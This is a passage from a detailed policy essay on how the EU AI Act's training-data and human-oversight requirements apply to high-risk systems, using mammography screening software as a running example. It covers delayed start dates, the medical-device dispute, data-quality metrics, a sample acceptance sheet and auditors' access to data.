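# Auditing Training Data and Building Human Oversight Before High-Risk AI Is Deployed

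## What the two requirements are and who enforces them

High-risk AI systems are those that must meet legal requirements before use because their errors can harm people's health, safety or rights. Examples include software that looks for tumours in medical images and software that ranks job applicants. The European Union has the most detailed law of this kind, the AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689), which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its requirements include that the data behind such a system meet a quality standard, and that people be able to notice and correct the system's errors while it runs. Neither requirement is binding yet. Legislators have moved the starting dates to December 2027 and August 2028, and they are still debating whether the two requirements should apply directly to medical devices.

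### From the image archive to the clinic

Suppose a company wants to sell software that reads screening mammograms, the breast X-rays that health services offer to women without symptoms. It gathers 200,000 past examinations from hospital archives as training data, the examples from which the model learns. Each examination has a label, "cancer" or "no cancer". Some labels will be wrong, and to find out how many, someone has to compare them with a reference standard, the best available determination of the true answer. That might be a biopsy for a suspicious image, or an expert panel or several years without cancer for an image that looked normal.

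The engineers use further examinations, the validation data, to tune the model. They keep others separate as test data to measure how well the finished model works. Data leakage occurs when the model has information during testing that it will lack in the clinic, for example because images of the same woman appear in both the training and the test data, or because a mark on the film reveals the answer. The test score is then too high.

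The company also has to state the system's intended purpose, which covers the use, users and patients the system is made for. This statement determines which population the system's data is legally judged against. That population would differ between software that supports a radiologist in routine screening and software that sorts women who have already found a lump, even if their code were identical.

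Under the AI Act, the company is the provider (the manufacturer in device law). Before the company may sell its product, the product must pass a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that it meets the legal requirements. The mammography system is assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation with official authority to assess certain products before sale. The hospital that buys the software is the deployer, and the radiologist who reviews the outputs and can correct, reject or stop them is the overseer. The supervisor is the public authority that enforces the rules.

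A careful hospital would start with a silent trial, running the software on live cases without letting its outputs affect anyone. It might then insert seeded errors, which are outputs known to be wrong, to measure whether its radiologists notice them. This would test for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The hospital might also grant only a staged authorisation, which keeps the system under close supervision until it has been shown to be safe. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name but does not require any of these three precautions.

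### What the law asks of the data

The wording now in force appears in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. Under Article 10, a provider must manage its training, validation and test data in a way that suits the system's intended purpose. It must account for where the data came from, why they were first collected, and how they were labelled and cleaned. It must also judge whether it has enough data of the right kind, look for biases that could endanger health or lead to unlawful discrimination, and identify gaps in the data.

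The provider must also state what it assumes the data measure. Suppose an archive records only the cancers that its own hospital diagnosed. A company that treats every other woman in the archive as healthy is making an assumption that may be false for women who moved away or went elsewhere for treatment.

The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the intended purpose. Their statistical properties must suit the people on whom deployers will use the system, and they must take account of the place and setting of use. A provider may combine data sets to meet these requirements, so one set can fill gaps in another. Article 42 presumes that a provider has met Article 10's requirement on setting if it has trained and tested its system on data that reflect the setting of use. Providers may also process sensitive personal data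 to look for bias, under strict conditions.

Article 10 does not specify how many wrong labels are too many, or how few women of a given group would make a set of 200,000 examinations unrepresentative. The natural place for such limits is in harmonised standards, the technical norms that European standards bodies write to give these requirements detail, but the standards are late. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the act in July 2026, gives their delay as one of the main reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

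### What the law asks of the people

Article 14 concerns design, so it falls on the provider. The company must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use, with measures proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. It can build some measures into the product and specify others for the hospital to carry out. Either way, the overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, spot malfunctions, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias.

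Article 14 sets only one numerical requirement, which applies to remote biometric identification systems, such as face recognition in a crowd. When such a system reports a match, at least two competent people must separately confirm it before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Many European screening programmes already have two radiologists read each mammogram, but this is clinical practice, not a requirement of Article 14.

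Article 26 sets out the hospital's duties. The hospital must use the system according to the provider's instructions, which have to include the expected accuracy, the oversight measures and, where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of patients. It must assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support the task needs. Where it controls the input, it must ensure that the images are relevant and representative for the intended purpose. It must monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or rights, it must suspend use and inform the company and the supervisor. A hospital that substantially modifies the system, or sells it on under its own name, also takes over the provider's duties.

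For uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as hiring, Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when a high-risk system is helping to decide about them. An AI system that reads mammograms is classified as high-risk through device law instead, so Article 26 does not require deployers to tell patients about it, though national law or professional rules may.

One weakness of this division of labour is that the company can supply a good override button and the hospital can appoint a well-qualified radiologist without anyone measuring whether that radiologist catches the software's mistakes late in the afternoon, after several dozen normal images. Article 9 requires the provider to test the system against metrics and probability thresholds that it has set beforehand. Since this testing must also establish compliance with the other requirements, including those on human oversight in Article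 14, a strict supervisor could argue that oversight needs a measured test too. No provision states this outright, and Article 26 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff.

### Who checks before sale, and who enforces afterwards

A system can be high-risk under the act in two ways. First, it can be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by a law listed in Annex I that requires assessment by an outside body. The mammography system qualifies this way because EU device law requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis. Second, a system can serve one of the purposes listed in Annex III, which include biometrics, education, hiring, credit scoring, access to welfare benefits and policing.

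| System | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Mammography reader | Notified body, within the device assessment | 2 August 2028 |
| Biometric identification | The provider, if it has applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Hiring, credit scoring, welfare eligibility | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
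| AI safety component in a machine | As machinery law prescribes | 2 August 2028, through machinery law |

Article 43 sets out these routes. For the mammography system, the notified body must examine both compliance with Articles 10 and 14 and the company's quality management as part of the device assessment. Notified bodies that already work under device law may do this if they meet conditions on independence and competence. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules start to apply to devices.

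A company that sells a hiring tool, by contrast, assesses its own work and signs its own declaration. No outsider has to examine the training data before employers use the tool to screen applicants. The company can also conclude that its tool is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task, as long as the tool does not profile individuals and the company documents its reasoning and registers the system. The Commission can later require notified bodies to assess these uses, taking into account how well self-assessment has worked and whether notified bodies have the capacity.

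After sale, national market surveillance authorities are mainly responsible for enforcement. For medical devices, this is by default the authority that already polices the device market. The provider must keep its technical documentation for ten years and demonstrate compliance when an authority makes a reasoned request. Authorities also have legal powers to see the data themselves. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can obtain documentation through the market surveillance authority. The Commission's AI Office oversees some systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, with exceptions for sectors with their own supervision.

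### What changed in July 2026

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus, moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for systems in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council attribute the delay to missing standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time.

The exemption for older systems may matter more than the dates. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the rules start, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption covers all operators, including hospitals. So a mammography system that first reaches a customer in July 2028 could remain in use for years with no duties under Articles 10, 14 or 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply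 by 2 August 2030 in any case, but the act's definitions in Article 3 do not include "public authority", and it is uncertain whether a public hospital counts as one.

This gives the company a reason to put its model on the market quickly and then avoid changing it. It is unclear whether retraining on new images counts as a significant change of design. The explanatory part of the regulation refers in one sentence to a design that "remains unchanged" and in another to "any significant change", and a retrained model with the same architecture could fit neither description.

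The Omnibus also allows the Commission to cut duplication between the AI Act and product law. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must adopt delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that identify where product law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act does. In those areas it may limit Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. That range includes Articles 10 and 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital's duties would remain. Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, or six if they extend the period.

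Legislators softened the staff literacy duty, citing the burden on small firms. Until July, providers and deployers had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Little changes for the radiologist who oversees the mammography system, because Article 26 still requires competence and training. The change matters more for the ward doctor who reads the software's result in a patient file but is not formally an overseer.

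The last relevant change narrows the term "safety component". A component now counts if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Functions that serve only convenience, efficiency or user assistance no longer count. In an X-ray machine, for example, an AI component that limits the radiation dose remains a safety component, but one that predicts which menu the radiographer will open next does not, unless a malfunction could hurt someone. The failure test is important because the provider itself declares the intended purpose. The change doesn't affect the mammography software, which is a medical device in its own right.

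### The dispute over medical devices

On 16 December 2025 the Commission published COM(2025) 1023, a proposal to simplify the EU's two device regulations, the MDR for medical devices and the IVDR for tests on samples such as blood. Most of it has little to do with AI. In a September 2026 trade column, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, Trevino lists looser classification for some devices, an end to fixed five-year recertification, and estimated savings of more than 3 billion euros a year from the whole package.

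The disputed clause, Article 4 of the proposal, would amend Annex I of the AI Act (Bundesärztekammer [German Medical Association], 2026). For products under the laws in Section A of that annex, the AI Act applies alongside the product law. For products under the laws in Section B, almost none of the Act applies directly, and the product law has to include equivalent requirements. The proposal would move devices from Section A to Section B. AI-specific requirements for device makers would then come from later acts under the MDR and IVDR.

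In July 2026 the Omnibus made the same change for machinery, moving the machinery regulation to Section B. To avoid a gap, it required the Commission to write the AI Act's requirements on data, oversight, quality management, logs, monitoring and incident reports into machinery law by 2 August 2028. That list omits Article 26, which requires hospitals to appoint competent overseers. If the device reform copies the machinery model, the AI Act would no longer impose this duty on hospitals, and it would fit awkwardly into device law, which mostly addresses manufacturers. Public debate has centred on companies and testing bodies, and this consequence for hospitals deserves more attention.

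Industry groups argue that the AI Act overlaps with existing device law. The DIHK (2026), the German chambers of commerce, argues that the MDR and IVDR already tightened the demands on manufacturers considerably, and that the AI Act adds complexity and a second layer of regulation for software. The VDGH, which represents the German diagnostics industry, wants AI rules placed within the device framework so that innovations reach patients sooner. A panel at a conference of regulatory specialists also called for a simpler framework, according to RAPS's *Experts call for streamlined EU AI framework, urge greater literacy*. MedTech Europe, the manufacturers' association, supports this direction but has complained that the drafting lacks legal clarity, Trevino reports. Until the Commission adopts the later acts, companies would have to guess where the boundary lies.

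The TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection organisations, leads the opposition. In September, it warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) of a "Sektor-Exit", in which medical devices would leave the AI Act as a side effect of a reform about something else. In December, in *Medizinprodukte*, it welcomed progress on the reform but predicted that fewer independent checks and weaker AI requirements would create safety gaps. It proposes lighter and cheaper checks for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, instead of lower requirements for everyone. The association has a financial interest in the outcome because some of its members earn money as notified bodies. Manufacturers also have one, since they would pay for fewer assessments.

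The argument that the AI Act overlaps with the MDR is fairly good for paperwork, since both laws require risk management, quality management and technical documentation. However, the AI Act already lets a device maker combine these in a single set of documents, and the delegated acts due in 2027 could remove more of the overlap. The argument is much weaker for data and oversight. The MDR requires clinical evidence and sound software development, but it has no counterpart to Article 10's list of requirements for training data or Article 14's provision on automation bias. The legislators' own position is unclear. In the same regulation, the European Parliament and Council wrote that the AI Act complements product law "without duplicating" it, and then moved machinery out because the two laws might overlap.

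A notified body would still assess the mammography system after the move, but without the requirements of Articles 10 and 14, at least until something replaced them. The most important detail in the final reform may therefore be whether the Commission gets a deadline for replacing them, as it did for machinery.

Neither side has much evidence. The Deutsche Sozialversicherung (2026), which speaks for Germany's statutory social insurers, objects that no robust, systematic data are publicly available yet on the problems the reform as a whole is meant to solve, such as products withdrawn from the market or shortages in care. Articles 10 and 14 have never applied, so no one can show that they prevent harm in hospitals.

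Each institution is now settling its position in the negotiations. The European Parliament's rapporteur presented a draft with more than 130 amendments on 1 July 2026. Parliament's public health committee has since approved a version that largely keeps the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. In late November, Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the full Parliament would vote in December. On 8 December the health ministers agreed on the Council's position, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Welcomes Agreement on Medical Device Regulations at EPSCO* (2026), which gives the view of a government that supports it. Parliament and Council must then agree on a common text. If they keep the move to Section B and finish before August 2028,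 Articles 10 and 14 may never apply directly to a mammography reader.

### What other countries check

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that analyses medical images before its maker may sell it. Most such products go through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market; newer or riskier kinds need a fuller review. No American statute sets a general standard for training data, as Article 10 does. But for software that detects and characterises suspicious lesions, FDA rules call for testing both the software alone and how well clinicians read images with its help. The tests with clinicians come closer to measuring human oversight than anything in Article 14, though clinicians could do better on average with the software and still miss its mistakes.

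Great Britain still regulates medical devices under 2002 rules derived from older EU directives. Independent approved bodies assess medium- and high-risk devices, while manufacturers themselves declare that the lowest-risk devices comply, and this class has included much software. The regulator also accepts many devices with an EU certificate, so weaker or stronger EU assessments would affect the devices used in British hospitals. A national commission has proposed changes for AI.

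Chinese rules address the data more directly. The National Medical Products Administration generally assigns its highest risk class to software that uses a new algorithm to help diagnose lesions. Its reviewers expect clinical evidence and documentation of how the company collected its images, who annotated them, and how it divided them into training and test sets.

South Korea's Ministry of Food and Drug Safety approves or certifies medical software according to its risk. Since January 2025, it has done so under a separate law on digital medical products. A general AI law took effect in January 2026, and its duties for "high-impact" AI include human oversight and apply to medical devices. South Korea now regulates medical AI under both device law and AI law, a combination that European manufacturers are asking the EU to end.

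## Setting a standard that a dataset can fail

Since Article 10 sets no numerical threshold for relevance, representativeness, freedom from errors or completeness, a supervisor who wants to reject a dataset needs another way to show that it falls short. Much of the rest of the law is easier to satisfy with documentation. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides the act's rules for high-risk systems into 87 requirements and finds that most oblige someone to run a process or produce a document, while only a minority directly address a risk specific to AI. A company with a data management plan and tidy records could meet such process and documentation requirements even if a tenth of its labels were wrong.

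### From legal words to measurements

The four requirements are not equally strict. The European Commission's *Article 10*, in the consolidated text of July 2026, requires data to be only sufficiently representative, and to be free of errors and complete only "to the best extent possible". The Commission's summary above the text, which has no legal force, omits both qualifiers.

The phrase "to the best extent possible" is awkward for a supervisor because it measures effort. A company with a poor archive could truthfully say that it has corrected every error it could find, even if its labels are still too unreliable to train on. The supervisor's best answer is probably the phrase that follows, "in view of the intended purpose". If the data cannot support the use that the company has declared, the difficulty of getting better data is no defence.

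Relevance is the simplest of the four to count. The company can check whether each examination comes from routine screening, whether the woman is in the intended age range, and whether hospitals still use that type of machine. *The METRIC-framework for assessing data quality for trustworthy AI in medicine* (Schwabe, Becker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 20-year-old set of cholesterol measurements, which is no basis for predicting patients' current risk of heart disease. The count also depends on what the software is for. Most images of women who had already found a lump would be irrelevant for screening software but relevant for software that sorts women with symptoms.

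Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026) explain in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality* that engineers often judge relevance by how much a variable improves prediction, whereas the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, also requires that personal data be necessary for the purpose. A woman's postcode, for example, might improve prediction without being necessary for the purpose.

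The obvious way to measure representativeness is to compare the make-up of the dataset with that of the future patients. *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hill number, which expresses how many groups a dataset effectively contains. In its common form, it is one divided by the sum of the groups' squared shares. Two groups of equal size give 1/(0.5² + 0.5²) = 2, and a split of 80 to 20 gives 1/(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 1.47. In a public collection of heart recordings, the researchers found a value of 2.00 for sex, and 1.47 in a subset they selected to contain 4,000 men and 1,000 women.

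For software that diagnoses heart disease in everyone, 2.00 is a good result. Breast screening programmes invite women, so a value close to 1 would be correct for the mammography data. The company should apply the measure to age bands or machine manufacturers instead. A dataset with a good overall mix can still have gaps. Schwabe and colleagues describe one that includes people aged 20 to 40, but only healthy ones, although the disease occurs at that age.

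Errors in images and errors in labels need different treatment. Noise in an image is not always a fault. If hospitals will feed the software grainy images, a model trained only on clean ones may perform badly, and Schwabe and colleagues note that adding noise to training data sometimes improves performance. Wrong labels are more clearly a defect, but a single error rate measures them poorly. Suppose 1,200 of the 200,000 training examinations show cancer. If all 1,200 were labelled "no cancer", the error rate would be only 0.6%. The dataset would pass a limit of 1%, yet it would contain no correctly labelled cancers for a model to learn from.

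Machine learning engineers usually measure completeness as the share of values that are missing. The heart recordings had complete signals but only 37% of the accompanying information, such as patient and device details. Becker and colleagues did not treat this as a sign of poor quality, because the list of 26 items was long and varied. Which values are missing matters more. A mammography dataset is usable without the radiographer's name, but not without the follow-up behind each "no cancer" label. Gaps in follow-up may not be random, since a woman already in treatment elsewhere is likely to miss her next screening. Wang and colleagues interpret the legal term "complete" more broadly, as also covering whole populations. That interpretation is in tension with the GDPR's principle that organisations should process no more personal data than they need.

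### The tools on offer

Several bodies have tried to turn these words into criteria. The oldest general set is the international ISO/IEC 5259 series. Part 1 supplies terms and examples, and BSI, the British standards body, published it as a European standard in *BS EN ISO/IEC 5259-1:2025* (2025). Part 2 contains the measures. Its scope, in CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-2* (2024), covers a model of data quality, ways to measure it and guidance on reporting, for organisations that want to achieve "their data quality objectives", so the objectives are the organisation's own. Part 3 covers management and expressly leaves out detailed methods and metrics, according to CEN and CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 5259-3* (2024). Part 4 describes how to organise the work, including the labelling.

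CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are writing two further standards to support Article 10 itself. These carry more legal weight because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standard on datasets, prEN 18284, is to define metrics for representativeness, relevance, completeness and correctness, according to the project description in *Artificial Intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN. Davenport (2025), the convenor of the working group, outlined the standard in *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*. It covers raw data and labels in separate chapters, follows a dataset from planning to retirement, and includes a clause on keeping test data independent.

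The companion standard on bias, prEN 18283, covers how to assess bias in datasets, reduce it, and limit the effects of any that remains. In June 2025 Davenport was still asking for help with the clause on measures of bias. This gap matters because a supervisor would need those measures to show that a dataset fails.

Both were still under development in July 2026, according to *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026) on Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) have allowed AI standards to skip the final formal vote if the preceding consultation goes well. They will address any comments in the next version, so the first European data standard could be published with known objections unanswered.

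Germany's Federal Office for Information Security published a draft catalogue, QUAIDAL, for comment in July 2025. It breaks the legal requirements down into building blocks, measures and metrics. heise online's *Data quality* reports that the catalogue contains ten central criteria, including representativeness and diversity, and 143 metrics and methods. It also comes in a machine-readable version that developers can build into their own software.

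METRIC is the tool closest to the mammography case because Schwabe and colleagues designed it for medical training data. They reviewed 120 studies, found 461 different terms for the qualities of data, and reduced them to 15 dimensions in five clusters: how people and devices made the measurements, how current the data are, whom they represent, how informative they are, and how consistent they are. The first version did not explain how to measure these dimensions. Becker and colleagues have since reorganised it into 26 dimensions and collected 60 metrics for the 14 that can be quantified. Decision trees help users choose among the metrics, for instance based on whether a true value exists for comparison.

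| Tool | Status | Pass marks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259 series | Published international standards | None; the organisation sets its own objectives |
| prEN 18284 (datasets) | Draft in July 2026 | None in the project description or the 2025 outline |
| prEN 18283 (bias) | Draft in July 2026 | None in the 2025 outline |
| QUAIDAL | First draft, July 2025 | None announced |
| METRIC and Metric Hub | Research, without legal status | None |

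In the trial on the heart recordings, the decision trees selected 16 metrics for 21,837 recordings from 18,885 patients. One metric showed that the patients' ages spanned 298 years. The data's owners had entered everyone over a certain age as 300 to protect their privacy. But the researchers could not calculate any metric for wrong labels, since most recordings had a label from only one person. A mammography archive that stores a single final verdict for each woman would have the same problem. Someone would have to read a sample again to estimate how many labels are wrong, which is the most important number on the list.

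### Numerical limits in China

China is one of the few countries with numerical standards for training data, which apply to services that generate text, images and other content for the public. The figures usually quoted come from a 2024 technical document. Under that document, a developer should not collect from a source if more than 5% of its content is unlawful or harmful. People checking the collected data should review at least 4,000 random samples and find at least 96% acceptable. If software does the checking, it should cover at least 10% of the data and find at least 98% of that portion acceptable.

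A national standard on the same subject, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025. It may have changed the figures, so anyone presenting them as current law should take them from the standard. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, provides an English translation in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026).

In the earlier document, a sample is acceptable if it contains none of 31 listed safety risks, according to the translation in ETO AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Chinese regulators use the word "safety" broadly. CSET notes that in a draft of a companion standard on training data, it included censoring content that criticises Communist Party rule. The rates measure how much objectionable material is left in the data, and nobody checks labels against biopsies to calculate them, so a mammogram with the wrong label would normally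 count as acceptable. If a supervisor still applied the 96% to labels, the company could have 8,000 wrong labels among its 200,000 examinations, more than six times the number of cancers.

The form of the Chinese rule is more useful than its values. It states how many samples to draw, what counts as a defect and what pass rate is too low, so two inspectors should reach the same verdict, though they may not in practice. CSET doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts of the new standard while its AI companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

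### Fixed limits or reasons for each case

The main argument for a fixed limit is that a company cannot move it after seeing its results. Makers of medical devices already work this way on the production line. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes how manufacturers validate the visual inspection of high-risk products such as heart valves. They typically have to show, with 95% confidence, that the inspection gives the correct result at least 99% of the time. Under the usual method, that means inspecting 299 test items with no missed defects. Staff must approve such criteria in advance and match them to the risk, so the limit still varies with the danger of a miss. A company also cannot add real cancers to a hospital archive as easily as a factory that lacks defective products can make some.

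Becker and colleagues doubt that universal limits for data can exist. The same flaw may ruin one system and hardly affect another, and most metrics only make sense as comparisons within a dataset. No one has systematically established how bad data must get before it damages a model. A badly chosen limit could also do harm. Becker and colleagues observe that including more varied patients and rarer cases can lower a model's average score while making it more useful in the clinic. A strict cap on image noise, for example, would give a company a reason to leave out the women who are hardest to position in the machine, and those women would then get the least reliable readings.

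Case-by-case justification avoids this problem, but it lets the company choose the metric, the comparison population and the explanation, possibly after it has learned which choices make its data look good. An inspector then has to refute a well-written argument without an agreed measure to test it against.

It would be better to require companies to set limits but let the values depend on the case. Before anyone checks the data, the company would write down each measure, its limit and the reason for that limit. The notified body could demand a stricter value, and after that the value would bind both sides. Article 9 already requires metrics and thresholds to be chosen before the system is tested, so this would extend that rule to the data. A few limits can be the same for everyone. For example, no patient should appear in both the training and the test data, whatever the disease. Supervisors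 could also publish the limits they have accepted, so that a company with a similar product would have to explain why it wants a looser one.

### What developers do now

Two studies led by the University of Amsterdam suggest that many developers would welcome clearer criteria but are not ready to meet them. Starting in November 2024, Wang and colleagues surveyed 185 people in 24 EU countries who work on machine learning products. Of these, 66% said they filled in missing values, but only 50% said they checked data for accuracy and reliability (95% confidence interval 43 to 57%). The unsolved problems they named included missing critical values (43%), a lack of documentation (41%), incorrect values (33%) and bias (30%). The most common reason for dealing with such problems, given by 68%, was their effect on the model's performance.

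That motive is a weak safeguard here, because performance on a company's own test data will not reveal a defect that the training and test data share, such as cancers that every hospital in the archive missed. The survey also found that people who worked on fair representation were more likely to report bias as an unsolved problem (a correlation of about 0.58). Wang and colleagues sensibly do not conclude that the work is useless, since teams probably take it up where bias is already visible.

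Wang, Groth and their co-authors interviewed 14 practitioners between April and December 2025 for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026). Several said attempts to make a model fairer rarely had clear acceptance criteria. One data scientist at a bank, whose managers wanted the model live, said it "becomes a negotiation rather than a quality decision". No organisation in the study had a single set of tools for testing bias that would satisfy Article 10. Another bank employee spent weeks each year on a 200-page compliance report, and an engineer could show what the team had tested last month but not what had happened at each step before that. In one company, the technical staff thought the lawyers were reviewing the procedures, while the lawyers thought the technical staff had them under control.

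Neither study measured the medical device industry. Participants came through professional contacts and described their own work, and only one of the 14 interviewees worked in health. Device makers may be better organised, because they have long had to keep records for outside assessors. Still, if a bank with more than 10,000 employees struggles to reconstruct where its data came from, a start-up that has bought images from six hospitals probably will too.

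### An acceptance sheet for the mammography data

Suppose the company intends its software to support radiologists who read routine digital mammograms of women aged 50 to 69, taken on machines from three manufacturers. It has 200,000 examinations for training and a separate 40,000 for testing. The sheet below shows what the company might agree with its notified body before the checks begin. The thresholds are illustrative, and clinicians would have to argue over each of them.

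| Criterion | Measure | Threshold | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Examinations that match the intended purpose | At least 98% of training data; all test data | Screening records, image headers, list of exclusions |
| "Cancer" labels | Labels that pathology contradicts or cannot confirm | At most 1% | Biopsy and surgery reports |
| "No cancer" labels | Labels that follow-up or an expert panel contradicts | At most 0.1% | Cancer registry match; second reading of a random sample |
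| Follow-up | "No cancer" examinations with a later screening result or registry check | At least 95% overall and 90% at every hospital | Linkage report for each hospital |
| Population mix | Share of each age band, breast density class and machine maker in the test data | Within one fifth of its share in the screening programme | Programme statistics |
| Cancers per group | Confirmed cancers in the test data for each of these groups | At least 50 | Counts checked against pathology |
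| Separation | Women who appear in both training and test data | None | Match of coded patient numbers; search for duplicate images |
| Origin | Examinations traceable to a hospital, a date and the person who labelled them | At least 99% | Records for a sample that the auditor chooses |

The two label limits differ because cancer is rare. If the limit for "no cancer" labels were also 1%, the training data could contain almost 2,000 women with cancer who are labelled "no cancer", compared with about 1,200 labelled "cancer". At 0.1%, about 200 women with cancer could be mislabelled. Showing that the rate is this low takes a much larger sample, and the company should have to show that the plausible upper limit of the error rate, not just the rate in the sample, is below the threshold. The company could use STANDING Together, a set of international recommendations on documenting who is represented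 in health data, to extend the list of groups.

A failure on any criterion should block the dataset. Becker and colleagues discuss combining metrics into a single grade, for example through a weighted average or a label like those on food packaging. With an average, a dataset with excellent follow-up could pass even if some women appeared in both the training and the test data, which would make every test result suspect. They also mention setting a minimum for each criterion, which avoids this problem.

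The evidence column is usable only if an outsider can inspect more than a summary. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that fully validating the quality of training data often takes more transparency than current policies require. For the mammography data, an auditor would need to choose the sample, see the images and compare their labels with the hospitals' records.

This company's test data would probably fail the requirement for cancers per group. At 6 cancers per 1,000 examinations, the data contain about 240 cancers. If women with extremely dense breasts make up a tenth of those screened and have cancer as often as the others, they account for about 24, less than half of what the sheet requires. Article 10 allows the company to combine datasets, so it could add cancers from other archives, along with healthy examinations from the same archives so that the source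 doesn't reveal which examinations show cancer. It could instead exclude these women from the software's intended purpose, but the hospital would then have to identify them and read their mammograms without the software.

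## Getting access to the data and tracing their origin

Nobody outside the company can apply the acceptance sheet without access to the data. Under the AI Act, notified bodies have a right to this access before a system is sold, and market surveillance authorities have it afterwards. Hospitals, patients and independent researchers have no comparable right.

### Who may see what

Article 74(12) entitles a market surveillance authority to "full access" to a provider's documentation and to its training, validation and test data, according to the amended text from Osborne Clarke. The authority may see only what is relevant and necessary for its tasks, and must keep it confidential. It can access them remotely through the company's systems, with security safeguards. It can get the source code only if it gives reasons, needs the code to assess compliance, and has already found that audits of the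 data and documentation do not settle the matter.

General EU market surveillance rules also let authorities inspect premises unannounced, and obtain a product under a false identity and take it apart. The AI Act lets them exercise both powers remotely where appropriate.

However, Article 74(12) binds only providers. A hospital that merely supplied old images is not a provider, so the authority cannot use it to get access to the hospital's archive. The MDR lets device authorities inspect a manufacturer's suppliers, but it is unclear whether a hospital that sold or donated images counts as a supplier.

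Annex VII gives notified bodies similar rights, and Article 43(3) applies parts of that annex to medical devices. The notified body for the mammography system may see all three datasets and demand further evidence or tests. If the company's tests do not satisfy the notified body, it must run its own. As a last resort, it can examine the model and its parameters. Since the July 2026 amendment, notified bodies for medical devices may also enter the premises where a company develops and tests its system and carry out periodic audits there.

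If the training data fail the assessment, the company has to retrain the model before it can apply again, and the notified body must explain what was wrong with the data. But a notified body gets access to the datasets only "where relevant", and no provision requires it to examine them every time. Companies choose and pay their notified body, which gives each body a reason to avoid a reputation for always asking to see the data.

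Companies do not routinely give the American FDA their training images. A company that wants to sell a mammography reader in the United States instead describes how it collected, labelled and divided its data, and submits its test results. Reviewers can request more, such as case-by-case results from a study with radiologists, and FDA inspectors can visit the manufacturer and read its development records. In draft guidance of January 2025, the FDA recommended that companies describe more fully where their data came from, how well the data match American patients and how they kept the test data separate.

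The European powers over medical devices may not last. If the reform of device law moves devices to Section B of Annex I, neither Article 43 nor Article 74 will apply to them. Authorities could still demand documentation under the MDR, but the MDR does not mention training data, so a company could dispute whether "documentation" includes 200,000 examinations.

Parliament wanted to move AI requirements into device law during the Omnibus negotiations. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) objected that copying the AI Act's requirements into device law would not close the gap. The Council insisted on keeping both sets of rules and prevailed, according to MedTech Europe.

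The delegated acts due by August 2027 pose a smaller threat to access because they cannot limit Articles 43 and 74, but they could still weaken access indirectly. An authority may see only what its tasks require, so if an act exempted devices from part of Article 10, a company could refuse to show data that was relevant only to that part.

### Whether disclosure can verify quality

Documents are much easier to provide than data, so it matters how much an auditor can establish from them. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, by researchers at Stanford University, argues that mandatory disclosure often fails in three ways.

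One problem is that the law requires the wrong kind of disclosure. A company can describe its dataset or its suppliers, answer whether a particular item is in the data, or give access to some or all of the data. A description is enough to show that the company used several sources or had a cleaning procedure, but an auditor needs a large random sample or the whole dataset to judge whether the data represent a population. No one can recover most of this information from the finished model. For example, querying an AI model that reads mammograms will not reveal whether the women consented or who labelled their images.

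Enforcement can also fail, and the paper's example is American food labels. In 1994 the FDA tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The two responsible agencies nevertheless abandoned random checks, and between 1998 and 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions against misleading labels. Finally, even accurate disclosures may change nothing if readers cannot understand them or have no better product to choose.

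The argument is convincing for the laws it mainly addresses, which require public statements about generative AI. Under California's AB 2013, OpenAI published a short notice, of little use to a buyer, that lists publicly available data, data from partners, data from users and trainers, and synthetic data.

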